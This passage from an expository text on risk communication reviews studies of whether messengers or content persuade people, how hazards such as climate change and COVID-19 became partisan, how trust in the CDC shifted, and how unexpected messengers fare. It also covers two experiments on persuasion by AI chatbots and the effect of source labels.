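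Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, varied the apparent author of a message. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, even though 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

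Many participants probably had little at stake in whether colleges pay athletes, so under the two-route theory the source should have mattered more. However, both labels described the author as an expert, and people may have cared about expertise but not about whether the expert was human.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found a source cue that did matter. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT. They instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

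Beforehand, a control group read nothing, and another group read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. Two more groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. One of those two groups also saw details of political donations by Sam Altman, the head of the company behind ChatGPT, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 in the control group, by 0.93 after the warning about party bias, and by 0.86 when that warning included Altman. This last warning therefore reduced the chatbot's effect by 28%, and cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning that the chatbot might be wrong made almost no difference, so people were apparently reacting to the possibility that it favored the other side.

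The split of 72% for content and 28% for the source may understate the source's share. All the participants started out agreeing with a mistaken belief, and some would probably have given a milder answer the second time without any conversation. The experiment had no comparable group that skipped the conversation, so the fall of 1.20 includes this drift. If drift accounted for 0.3 of the fall, the conversation itself would have caused a fall of 0.9, and the strongest warning would have removed 0.34 of that, or about 38%.

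The transcripts also show that participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. Distrust seems to have made them work harder at resisting the chatbot. If people used the source to avoid thinking, the warning would have given them an easy excuse to ignore the chatbot, and they should have written less.

This result need not conflict with the finding by Tappin and colleagues that arguments keep their full effect when a party leader disagrees. The leader's disagreement was not about whoever made the argument, whereas the warning about ChatGPT concerned the speaker itself. In the village, a popular councillor's opposition to the mast might reduce support for it while the health agency's leaflet still increased support. If the councillor said that the agency was working for his opponents, the leaflet itself would probably become less persuasive.

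### When each one matters more

The messenger is most likely to matter more than the content when the possible sources range from admired to despised, as with Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. Its influence is also greater when the audience has no settled opinion, has little reason or ability to weigh the arguments, and must decide soon. Content matters more when people have a stake in the outcome and can follow the reasoning, when the messages differ in substance, and when the audience finds every available source at least tolerable.

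An agency whose leaflet has failed should therefore find out how villagers see the agency before looking for a new signatory. If most of them already believe the agency, adding a professor's name would probably achieve little, and the agency would do better to answer the questions the first leaflet missed. If villagers think the agency is working against them, a better text will still persuade some, but a different signatory could help more, especially if the village votes next week.

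Both the source and the content may have little effect on people who have argued about a hazard for years, such as villagers in a long dispute over a mast. When Frewer and colleagues varied both the information about genetically modified food and its named source, shoppers' attitudes barely changed.

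## How do hazards that once worried both parties become partisan?

A hazard is partisan when people's views of it depend on which party they support. Few hazards start out partisan. Radiation from a phone mast has no obvious connection with taxes or immigration, and supporters of any party might worry about it.

Suppose, though, that the mast becomes an issue in a council election. One party's leader says masts endanger children, and the other's accuses her of frightening parents to win votes. The local paper covers the quarrel for weeks, so its readers learn which party holds which view. Some adopt their own leader's view, and some turn against whatever the rival leader says. A neighbour who never follows politics goes on judging the mast as he did before.

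In 1992 the American political scientist John Zaller set out a general theory which predicts that when party leaders agree, the people who follow politics most closely are the most likely to share the agreed view, whichever party they support. When leaders disagree, those same people divide most sharply by party. In an invented example, half of the inattentive voters in each party think masts are dangerous. If both leaders say masts are dangerous, 80% of attentive voters in each party might agree. If the leaders disagree, 80% of attentive voters in one party might think masts are dangerous, compared with 20% in the other.

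For a villager who cannot judge whether radio waves are dangerous, following a leader who shares her values can be as sensible as relying on an agency she trusts.

### Cohen's welfare experiments

The basic experiment on party cues was about welfare, not a hazard. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave liberal and conservative students a made-up newspaper report about a welfare programme. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. The harsh version paid $250, with partial insurance and none of the extras. Some students read that 95% of Democrats in the House of Representatives supported the programme, along with 10% of Republicans. The others read the reverse. Their average support, on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows:

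| Programme | Supported by | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh | Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous | Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh | Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals and conservatives each preferred their own party's welfare programme, even when the Democratic one was harsh and the Republican one generous. In a second experiment, liberal students who read nothing about the parties favoured the generous version (4.75 against 3.31), so the content did matter to them when they had nothing else to go on. Students who felt they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as the other students did.

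Cohen concludes that the party's position eliminated the influence of content, which seems too strong. When Republicans supported the programme, both groups rated the generous version more than a point higher. Students may have given a party credit for acting out of character. The party's position still made about twice as much difference as the content did, although each figure in the table comes from only about nine students.

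The students still thought about the policy when they knew the parties' positions. In a third experiment, they said they had read just as carefully as students who didn't know the positions, and they remembered as many details. A fourth experiment suggests that the cue changed what they imagined the policy to be. Liberal students read about a job training scheme that liberals generally liked, and some also read that Democrats opposed it. Of those who weren't told this, 76% wrote an editorial in favour of the scheme, while 71% of those who were told wrote one against it. Those who were told imagined that the scheme offered menial work, while the others pictured decent jobs.

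If people already think hard but have a different policy in mind, telling them to think harder should not help much. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports a study by Ryan McKay and a colleague in which clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow their party, but encouragement to think harder had no measurable effect.

Cohen's students also denied that their party had influenced them. In the first experiment, they rated the proposal's details at 5.71 out of 7 as a reason for their opinion, and the views of typical Democrats or Republicans at 3.25. A survey that asks people why they worry about a hazard will therefore probably miss much of their party's influence.

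These experiments are good evidence that party cues can change opinions, because students were randomly assigned to see different cues. They are a poor guide to the effect's size outside the laboratory, because real parties are rarely so united and the newspaper reports quoted politicians, so students saw arguments as well as positions. When Cohen removed the quotations in a follow-up with 29 students, news that Democrats opposed the generous programme lowered liberals' support from 5.20 to 4.07, a smaller change than before. Tappin and colleagues later found that arguments keep their effect when a party leader disagrees, which also suggests that cues seldom eliminate the effect of a message's content.

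Cohen also could not tell whether students were following their own party or rejecting the other one, because whenever one party supported a programme, the other opposed it.

### Climate change

In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Four years later, as president, he signed the United Nations climate convention. The parties' leaders diverged on climate change after the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty to cut emissions. Al Gore, the Democratic vice-president, helped negotiate the treaty, and President George W. Bush, a Republican, rejected it in 2001.

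Voters also moved apart. In Gallup's polls, 49% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats said in 2001 that global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2010 the figures were 29% and 70%. The gap had grown from 11 points to 41, and Republicans accounted for two-thirds of the growth. Public concern then rose during the 2010s, but largely among Democrats, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind*.

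*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) tested whether this pattern came from political leaders. If it did, doubt about climate change should be most common among the conservatives who hear the most political news. Tesler found that it was, and that news intake was perhaps the best predictor of conservatives' doubts.

In the 1990s, by contrast, before the media presented climate change as a party matter, Tesler found that conservatives who followed politics were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. Zaller's theory predicts this pattern for a period when political leaders had not yet divided over the issue. The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that conservatives were always bound to reject climate science once they had heard enough about it.

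Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republicans came to doubt climate change in reaction to Democratic leaders rather than by following their own. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001, and used a computer to track what party leaders and others contributed to news coverage. Messages from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans.

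Some of the history fits this. Republican voters were becoming more sceptical about climate change while their leaders were still sending mixed signals. John McCain, the party's presidential candidate in 2008, proposed a limit on carbon emissions. Gore, meanwhile, had become the most famous person in the world on the subject, and a Republican who knew nothing else about climate change probably knew that he was worried about it.

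But 14 years of quarterly figures make only 56 observations, and much else happened in those years, including a deep recession that gave people other worries. Democrats also tend to talk about climate change when they have a bill to pass, which is when Republicans and industry groups attack it, so the effect of the Democratic message is hard to separate from the effect of the reply. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment with 3,000 Americans, and they interpret the combined results as evidence that people react to cues from the other side.

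Tesler's own survey experiment suggests that Americans would be less sceptical if more Republicans in Congress believed in man-made warming. The two findings are compatible, because Republicans may have become sceptical partly because Democrats were warning about warming, and might still have changed their minds if enough of their own leaders had done the same.

### COVID-19

Climate change took about 20 years to become as partisan as it was in 2010, but the coronavirus became that partisan within a few months. In early 2020, according to KFF, an American health policy research organisation, 85% of Americans, including 90% of Republicans, trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, for information about the virus.

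Leaders were already talking about the virus in different ways. In *Elusive consensus*, Green, Edgerton and colleagues (2020) studied tweets by members of Congress at the start of the pandemic. They measured polarization by how accurately they could work out a member's party from the text and date of a tweet, which would have been difficult if both parties had been saying the same things.

Scientific American reports that Democrats tweeted about the virus almost twice as often as Republicans between mid-January and the end of March. Democrats often used the words "health", "testing" and "leave", as in sick leave, while Republicans preferred "together", "China" and "business". A voter who heard mainly from Republicans would have heard about the virus less often, and more as a problem for trade and foreign policy than as a threat to their own health, even though none of these words implies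 that the virus was harmless.

The study shows that leaders divided early, but it didn't measure what voters thought. Voters were certainly divided later. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports Gallup polls in which the share of Republicans who rated the CDC's work as excellent or good fell from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021. By autumn 2021, about 90% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans said they had had at least one dose of a vaccine.

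*A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* found that Canadian politicians of all parties treated the virus as serious in the early months of the pandemic, and so did their voters. It drew on 33,142 tweets from members of parliament, internet searches and a national survey. Canada differs from the United States in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it does show that a new and frightening disease doesn't have to divide people by party.

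Some experiments on COVID-19 found that the messenger mattered, but APSA's *The Effects of Source Cues and Issue Frames During COVID-19* describes an American study, carried out two months into the crisis, in which changing the source and wording of messages had no detectable effect. The researchers thought that party leaders and the media had already shaped people's opinions, which left public health messages at a disadvantage. That may be right, but the result would be the same if sources had never mattered much, and an experiment that started after two months cannot distinguish the two explanations.

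### When the other party takes over the agency

The CDC has since become close to a natural experiment, because control of the agency passed from one party to the other while its name stayed the same. President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines, his health secretary. In January 2026 the CDC announced a new childhood vaccine schedule. Together with changes that began in October 2025, the new schedule cut the number of diseases covered by routine vaccination from 17 to 11 (KFF, 2026).

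Gallup and KFF followed opinion through these changes, as did *One Year In* (2026), which draws on two polls by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation.

| Poll | Question about the CDC | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, September 2023 to January 2026 | Trust it for reliable vaccine information | 88% to 55% | About 40% to 43% |
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, spring 2025 to spring 2026 | Trust its health recommendations | 92% to 34% | 63% to 67% |
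| Gallup, reported by Adkins, 2024 to 2026 | Rate its work excellent or good | 65% to 20% | 19% to 32% |

All three show trust falling sharply among Democrats, but by different amounts. CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* reports another poll, from March 2026, in which 66% of Democrats trusted the CDC, down from 81% the previous June. The Harvard figure from almost the same month is 34%. That difference is too large to be sampling error and probably comes from the questions asked. A Democrat could trust what the CDC has long published about measles and still reject the advice of its new leaders.

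Republican trust recovered much less than Democratic trust fell. In Gallup's polls, the share of Republicans giving the CDC a good rating fell by 54 points between 2019 and 2021 and has since regained 16. The Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary* reports that KFF's figure for Republican trust rose to 51% in April 2025. It had fallen back to 43% by January 2026. Yet 80% of Republicans approved of what the federal health agencies had been doing, compared with 14% of Democrats, according to PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*.

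This lopsidedness may arise because people react more strongly against the other side than in favour of their own. It could also be that trust is easier to lose than to regain, or that Republicans like Kennedy but still distrust the civil servants who work for him. Brian Castrucci of the de Beaumont Foundation told PBS that steady distrust is unsurprising in a party that favours small government.

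The CDC's advice changed as well as its leaders, so party loyalty doesn't explain the whole collapse in Democrats' trust. Someone who thought the old vaccine schedule was right has a good reason to trust the agency less now that it has dropped part of that schedule. Among Democrats who had heard about the new schedule, 80% told KFF it had made them less trusting of federal health agencies.

The dates help a little to separate the two. In KFF's polls, Democratic trust had already fallen from 88% to 64% by September 2025, before the changes to the schedule began. That drop accounts for 24 of the 33 points lost by January 2026. Trust in vaccine information from the Food and Drug Administration, which approves vaccines, followed a similar course. Between September 2023 and spring 2025, it fell from 86% to 67% among Democrats and rose from 42% to 52% among Republicans (WYDaily, 2025).

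Much of the shift therefore came before the new advice, though Democrats knew Kennedy's views on vaccines when he took the job and may have guessed what was coming. Yet in the Harvard poll, 92% of Democrats still trusted the CDC's recommendations in March 2025, two months after Trump took office. The loss of trust evidently spread beyond the agencies under new leadership, since public trust in state health departments, which Kennedy does not run, fell from 80% to 66%.

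### Do leaders follow their voters?

Politicians want votes, so they have good reason to learn what their supporters think and repeat it. Conservatives who dislike regulation had a motive to doubt climate change before any leader suggested it, because accepting it would mean more regulation. Leaders also can't always change their followers' minds. In August 2021, a crowd at a rally in Alabama booed Trump when he recommended the COVID-19 vaccines, although his administration had paid to develop them.

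The timing suggests that this does not fully explain the partisan split over climate change. Doubt was most common among conservatives who followed the news, and attentive conservatives had believed the scientists in the 1990s. There would be little reason to expect either if doubt had started among ordinary conservatives. Tesler also found that the United States was the only country where interest in politics significantly predicted both conservatives' scepticism and liberals' belief, although conservatives elsewhere dislike regulation too. The doubt could also have come from industry-funded think tanks, which attentive conservatives were the most likely to hear from and which were trying to persuade politicians at the same time.

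The test comes out the other way for evolution. Conservatives who followed the news were no more likely to reject evolution than those who did not, and Tesler's experiment suggested that a growing consensus in Congress would not reduce doubts about it. Presumably voters get their views on evolution from sources other than politicians, such as church, and politicians go along with them.

It is harder to tell whether leaders or voters divided first over COVID-19, because they did so within weeks of each other. The order is clearer for the change at the CDC. Democratic voters did not want to distrust the agency in 2024, and Democratic leaders were not following their voters' lead when Trump appointed Kennedy.

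Timing can establish that one change came before another, but something else may have caused both. Experiments show that a cue can change opinions, usually for a few minutes and in answers to a questionnaire, but not that cues caused the long divergence over climate change. The two kinds of evidence agree on climate change, so the case that leaders drove the divergence is fairly good. But leaders and voters almost certainly influenced each other, because once most Republican voters were sceptical, Republican politicians who warned about the climate risked their careers.

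### Hazards that stayed less divided

If leaders cause the division, hazards they agree on should not become partisan. Ozone depletion is the usual example. Ronald Reagan's administration backed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to cut production of ozone-destroying chemicals, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0. In 1995, a few House Republicans tried to undo the American phase-out of these chemicals, but they failed.

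But ozone is a weaker test than it looks because the problem was cheap to solve. Manufacturers were developing substitutes, and most people only had to buy a different spray can, whereas cutting carbon emissions affects how people heat their homes and get to work. The low cost may explain why leaders agreed about ozone and why voters did too.

Vaccines allow a closer comparison, since pollsters can ask the same people about several of them. In a January 2026 KFF poll, at least 80% of people in every party were confident that the polio vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine were safe for children. For the hepatitis B vaccine, 85% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans were confident, and for the COVID-19 vaccine, 79% and 28% were. Republicans have not turned against vaccination in general, and the gap is widest for the COVID-19 vaccine, which politicians have fought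 about most.

The age of the vaccines could also explain this. Most parents had the polio and MMR vaccines as children and formed an opinion of them long before Kennedy took office, whereas everybody first encountered the COVID-19 vaccines during a political fight. Cohen expected party cues to have less effect when people already thought the merits of something were clear.

The MMR vaccine may soon provide a test of the two explanations. In autumn 2026 Trump issued an executive order calling for changes that include splitting the vaccine into three injections. KFF reported in October that confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines was still high in both parties, although about half of parents wrongly believed that spacing vaccines out is healthier for children. Republican confidence in the combined injection should hold if familiarity protects trust in an old vaccine, but if leaders'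 cues can undo even a settled opinion, it should fall, first among the Republicans who follow politics most closely.

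## Do unexpected messengers persuade people on climate change and vaccines?

If party leaders can divide people over a hazard, a leader who breaks with the party might bring some of them back together. Campaigners on climate change and vaccines have therefore looked for unexpected messengers, meaning speakers whose message goes against what the audience sees as the speaker's own interest or political side. One example is a Republican who warns about global warming. In the village, it would be a phone company engineer who called the company's mast dangerous.

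### Why a surprising speaker might persuade

One explanation is that the speaker has something to lose by giving the message. The engineer could lose his job over the warning, so villagers will probably assume that he believes it. In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested this idea with a political speech in favour of protecting the environment. The speech was more persuasive when the speaker's background or audience had led people to expect a pro-business view. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed mathematically that a biased adviser can be very useful, because advice that goes against the bias is strong evidence.

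An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a villager thinks there is a 20% chance that the mast is dangerous. Because the engineer has a lot to lose, she believes he would speak up only 40% of the time if it were dangerous, and 2% of the time if it were safe. She expects a lawyer who earns fees from suing phone companies to warn her 95% of the time if it were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were safe.

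Imagine 1,000 villages like hers, 200 of them with dangerous masts. The engineer would warn 80 of those 200 and 16 of the 800 villages with safe masts, so 80 of the 96 villages he warned (83%) would be in danger. The lawyer would warn 190 villages with dangerous masts and 480 with safe ones, so only 190 of the 670 villages he warned (28%) would be in danger.

| Speaker | Chance of danger before | After a warning | After silence |
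|---|---|---|---|
| Company engineer | 20% | 83% | 13% |
| Lawyer who sues phone companies | 20% | 28% | 3% |

The engineer's silence barely reassures her, because he would probably keep quiet even if there were a danger, but she can take some comfort if even the lawyer sees nothing to sue over.

All of this depends on what the villager believes about the engineer's motives. If she hears that he is in a dispute with the company over pay, she may decide he would raise a false alarm 20% of the time. His warning would then increase her estimate to only 33%.

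The other explanation is that the speaker shows the audience that it is acceptable for people on their side to hold this view. According to *Vaccine communication*, a review of the field, vaccination decisions became a way for some Americans to signal their political identity during the COVID-19 pandemic. A Republican might want the vaccine but worry about what getting it would suggest about his politics. An endorsement from a Republican leader would ease that worry without telling him anything new about the vaccine.

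The two explanations make different predictions about who will be persuaded. A warning that the speaker takes a risk to give is evidence for anyone, so a Republican who warns about the climate should also persuade Democrats and independents. If the warning works by giving people permission to agree, it should matter mainly to other Republicans.

### Republicans who correct other Republicans

The political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs describe the best-known climate experiment in The Monkey Cage (2018), a politics blog. They recruited 1,338 people online to read an article in which a Republican senator called the science of climate change unsettled. The article ended there for some participants, while the others also read a correction that gave the scientific consensus. Benegal and Scruggs attributed the correction to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians,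 but otherwise kept its wording almost the same, including a quotation about deferring to the experts.

The scientists' correction made people moderately more likely to accept that there was a consensus. Republicans and independents responded most to the Republican politicians, particularly on whether climate change was serious, where the effect was up to 15% larger than for the scientists. Democrats also agreed more after a correction from a Republican than after one from a Democrat. The responses of independents and Democrats fit the cost explanation better than the permission explanation. In UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, Benegal and Scruggs also favour the cost explanation, saying that such statements surprise everyone and may be more persuasive because they are costly to make.

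Republican messengers' advantage over scientists is less certain than their advantage over Democrats. Only about a fifth of the participants were Republicans, which left fewer than 70 in each group. In an earlier pilot with 970 people, Republican participants who read only the denial rated the evidence for warming at 6.4 out of 10. The average was 6.5 after a correction from Democrats, 7.2 after one from scientists and 7.6 after one from Republicans. With about 50 Republican participants in each group, chance could easily produce the gap between 7.2 and 7.6. Among all the pilot's participants, ratings were slightly higher after a correction from scientists than after one from Republicans (8.5 against 8.4).

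The Republicans in the correction were also reporting scientists' findings. They may have made the scientists more believable without being more believable themselves, and a politician with no scientists to cite might have been much less persuasive.

Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, used a wider range of speakers. Their 1,850 participants read an appeal for action on climate change that stressed either environmental damage or national security. The appeal was attributed to climate scientists, military leaders, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or to no source.

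Republicans who read the environmental appeal from their own leaders saw a greater threat to the environment than those who read it without a source, and were more likely to accept that scientists agreed about climate change. When the security appeal came from Republican leaders, Republicans' belief that politics drives climate research fell by almost one point on a seven-point scale. When the environmental appeal came from Democratic leaders, Republicans became more convinced that climate change was a hoax. Both appeals strengthened the belief that climate change threatens national security when they came from military leaders.

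Surprisingly, attributing the environmental appeal to climate scientists did not strengthen it, and people who read the security appeal from scientists were less sure that climate change was happening than people who read it with no source. Perhaps they thought climate scientists should not be talking about war. But the result could also be due to chance. Bolsen and colleagues compared eight combinations of source and appeal with the versions that had no source, on seven questions, which makes 56 comparisons even before they looked at each party separately. They reported results at the 10% level of significance, so about six such results would be expected by chance if the source never mattered. The finding on political motives (p = 0.01) is more credible than most of the others, and it is also the most expected under the cost explanation.

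*The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) reported more discouraging results from a later experiment on climate change, vaccines and COVID-19. Corrections that cited a scientific consensus did no better than plain ones, even with an endorsement from the reader's own party.

### A month of advertisements

Outside a survey, people can ignore a message or soon hear it contradicted, so Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested unexpected messengers in real advertising in a study published in 2021. According to The Journalist's Resource, they ran online videos for a month in the summer of 2019 in two competitive congressional districts, near St. Louis and Atlanta. They randomly chose which ZIP codes would get the videos, and people there received about seven each.

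The speakers were a retired Air Force general, an evangelical Christian who studies the climate, the Republican head of a think tank, and Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman. Inglis had suffered the kind of setback described in the theory when he lost his party's primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change.

The researchers surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 after it. In the second survey, Republicans in the two sets of postal districts answered as follows:

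| Belief about global warming | Saw the videos | Did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| It is real | 40% | 33% |
| Humans cause it | 29% | 19% |
| It will harm future generations | 41% | 25% |

These are large differences for an advertising campaign. The second survey included 540 Republicans, or about 270 per group if evenly divided, so the margin of error on each difference is around eight points. The 16-point gap is probably not due to chance, though the seven-point gap could be. The true margins are probably somewhat wider because the researchers assigned whole postal districts to each group instead of individuals.

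Democrats in the areas with the videos were also more likely to say that warming was real (93% against 87%) and that humans caused it (85% against 76%). The speakers may have persuaded people outside their own party, as the cost explanation predicts, or the videos may simply have been good. The campaign had no version in which a Democrat or an unknown narrator presented the same facts, so it can't show how much the choice of speakers mattered. The researchers didn't measure how long the effects lasted, and they asked about beliefs, not about how people voted or how much fuel they used.

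### The Pope and conservative Catholics

In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, an encyclical (a letter on Catholic teaching) that called for action on climate change. Francis had an audience of millions, and to conservative American Catholics he was an unexpected messenger because he was a religious leader taking the other side's position on a political question.

That autumn, Edward Maibach and colleagues reported that 17% of Americans, and 35% of American Catholics, said the Pope had influenced their views on global warming. But people can misjudge what has influenced them, as Cohen's students did, and Catholics may want to believe that they listen to the Pope.

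Nan Li and colleagues (2016) used national surveys from before and after the encyclical and found much less encouraging results. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned about climate change than other liberals, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics who knew about it also gave the Pope less credibility on the subject. Many seem to have resolved the disagreement between their church and their political allies by deciding that the Pope knew little about the climate.

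Some of this apparent backlash may be scepticism that already existed. Conservatives who follow the news were the most sceptical about climate change long before 2015, and they were presumably also the most likely to hear about the encyclical. Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues (2017) avoided that problem with an experiment in which they showed some Americans a photograph of Pope Francis before asking them about climate change. Those who saw it were more likely to see climate change as a moral issue, and Republicans seemed to respond at least as much as Democrats. But glancing at a photograph challenges people's political views much less than hearing weeks of argument about whether the Pope should stay out of politics.

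### Pairing arguments with advocates

Researchers have tested the same idea with vaccines since before COVID-19. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2010) studied the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer. Several American states were then debating whether to require it for schoolgirls. The researchers gave 1,538 adults arguments for and against the vaccine, attributed to fictional experts whose photographs and book titles suggested their values. Some experts seemed to favor traditional authority and free markets, while others seemed to be egalitarians who wanted the government to do more.

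When the experts took the positions most people would expect, with the traditional one opposing the vaccine and the egalitarian one supporting it, participants with traditional values and those with egalitarian values disagreed more about it. When the experts swapped arguments, the two groups disagreed less. The arguments stayed the same, so the difference must have come from which expert made each one.

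A surprising speaker can also make a bad argument more persuasive, so less division does not necessarily mean more accurate beliefs. In the swapped version, an expert with egalitarian values told people the vaccine was risky, and an egalitarian who found him convincing moved away from the medical evidence.

### Trump, Biden and a Christian scientist

In March 2021 Sophia Pink and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,480 Republicans who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine. Reported intentions to get vaccinated were 5.7% higher among those who saw an endorsement by Donald Trump than in a neutral control group, and 7.0% higher than among those who saw an endorsement by Joe Biden. Biden's endorsement also made participants less willing to encourage others to get the vaccine.

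Trump's endorsement worked mainly by changing how much participants thought Republican politicians would want them to get vaccinated. This suggests that it persuaded people more by signalling that vaccination was acceptable for Republicans than by showing that Trump would give something up to recommend it. He was not clearly giving anything up, since he was claiming credit for the vaccines at the time. He was an unexpected messenger in the sense that his party had become associated with doubts about them.

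Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) report a similar result in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*. They showed unvaccinated Trump voters a short video of either Trump endorsing the vaccine or a public health expert giving facts about it. Compared with a control group, those who saw Trump were 85% more likely to answer yes rather than no when asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. The experiment had only 387 participants across all its groups, so the true effect could be much smaller.

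A speaker can also be unexpected because of who he is, even if his message is not. Chu, Pink and Willer (2021), in *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts*, recruited 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians who were at least moderately religious. All saw Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, answer questions about the COVID-19 vaccines. Half were also told that Collins was a Christian and saw him open by professing his faith in Jesus.

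| Outcome (100-point scale) | Effect of mentioning his faith |
|---|---|
| Belief that he shares one's values | +14.2 |
| Trust in him | +8.4 |
| Willingness to encourage others to get vaccinated | +1.7 |
| Intention to get vaccinated | +1.5 |

Value similarity produced trust here, much as Earle and Cvetkovich had argued, but that trust barely increased willingness to be vaccinated. The effects were significantly larger among the most religious participants, though Chu and colleagues don't report testing this for the effect on shared values.

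By their analysis of the causes, the gain in shared values should have raised intentions by 3.4 points, but intentions rose by only 1.5. Either shared values matter less than the analysis implies, or the talk of Jesus also put some people off, lowering intentions by about two points. Collins is a Protestant, and some participants may have been Christians of another kind, or Christians who preferred to keep religion out of medicine.

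### Counting doses

Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, measured vaccinations rather than intentions, since people who say they will get vaccinated may not do it. They made a 27-second advertisement from news clips, mostly from Fox, in which Trump recommended the COVID-19 vaccine. In October 2021 they spent just under $100,000 showing it on YouTube in 1,014 American counties, picked at random from those where fewer than half of the residents had been vaccinated.

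They had good reason to choose Trump. In their survey that summer, 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in his advice about the vaccine, compared with 23% for their personal doctor and 11% for the scientific community.

The advertisement added about 103 first doses in the average county where it ran. The total across those counties was 104,036 extra doses, at a little under a dollar each. A Swedish experiment that paid people to get vaccinated spent about $24 per extra dose.

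But the estimate is very uncertain. Larsen and colleagues give a one-tailed p-value of 0.097, which considers only whether the advertisement helped. Allowing for the possibility that it put people off doubles this to 0.19, and the usual 95% range would be from about 52 fewer doses per county to 257 more. When the researchers analysed vaccination rates and gave larger counties more weight, the effect was no longer significant even at the 10% level.

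The advertisement's true effect was also probably smaller than the central figure. YouTube showed it 11.6 million times, and about 12% of viewers watched to the end, which makes roughly 1.4 million complete viewings. The central figure therefore implies one extra dose for every 13 complete viewings. Some viewers would have got the message from the first few seconds, but advertisements rarely change behaviour on anything like this scale. The effect could be much smaller and still be good value. At the bottom of the researchers' 90% range, a dose would have cost about $59, which is less than some estimates for the lotteries that American states held to encourage vaccination.

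The effect was 259 doses larger in counties where Trump had won less than 69.4% of the vote than in the others. If the two halves average out to 103, there were about 230 extra doses in the counties below that threshold and a slight decrease in those above it. Perhaps people in the strongest Trump counties had neighbours as hostile to the vaccine as the Alabama crowd that booed him, and his endorsement could not overcome that pressure.

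The extra doses appeared mainly towards the end of the campaign and in the two weeks after it. The gap between counties then began to shrink, although the figures became too noisy to draw firm conclusions from. If the shrinkage was real, some people may have had a dose a few weeks earlier than they otherwise would have.

Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that a good advertisement without Trump might have worked as well. As in Goldberg's trial, the control group saw no equivalent message from someone else, so the two most realistic studies of unexpected messengers are also the least informative about whether the messenger caused the result.

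### Endorsements that backfired

*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence, and the least favourable to famous endorsers. It reports ten experiments with 85,191 American respondents between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine was available, researchers asked people how likely they would be to take one, after telling some of them that a particular person had endorsed it. Trump's endorsement lowered the share who said they were likely to take it by 9.2 percentage points, putting Democrats off but attracting some strong Republicans. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. When people read that both men had endorsed the vaccine, the negative effect of Trump's endorsement disappeared.

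This is weak evidence against unexpected messengers, because Trump wasn't one. He was running for re-election, had promised a quick vaccine and stood to gain if people believed in it, so Democrats would have seen him as they would the lawyer in the earlier example.

In the second round, in April 2021, the researchers questioned only the 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated. By then everyone taking part had been offered a vaccine or soon would be. No endorsement raised vaccination intentions on average, including those from Trump, Fauci and the basketball player LeBron James. Biden's lowered intentions by 9.7 points and Barack Obama's by 10.9, and both unvaccinated Democrats and unvaccinated Republicans reacted badly. The effects of Trump's endorsement on Democrats and Republicans no longer clearly differed.

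Only a month earlier, Pink and colleagues had found that Trump could persuade unvaccinated Republicans. The results may differ because their participants saw Trump's case for the vaccine, whereas Baxter-King and colleagues added one sentence saying that he had endorsed it. When a politician explains why he took the vaccine, people hear an argument as well as a name. Without that argument, they may only wonder why politicians keep promoting the vaccine.

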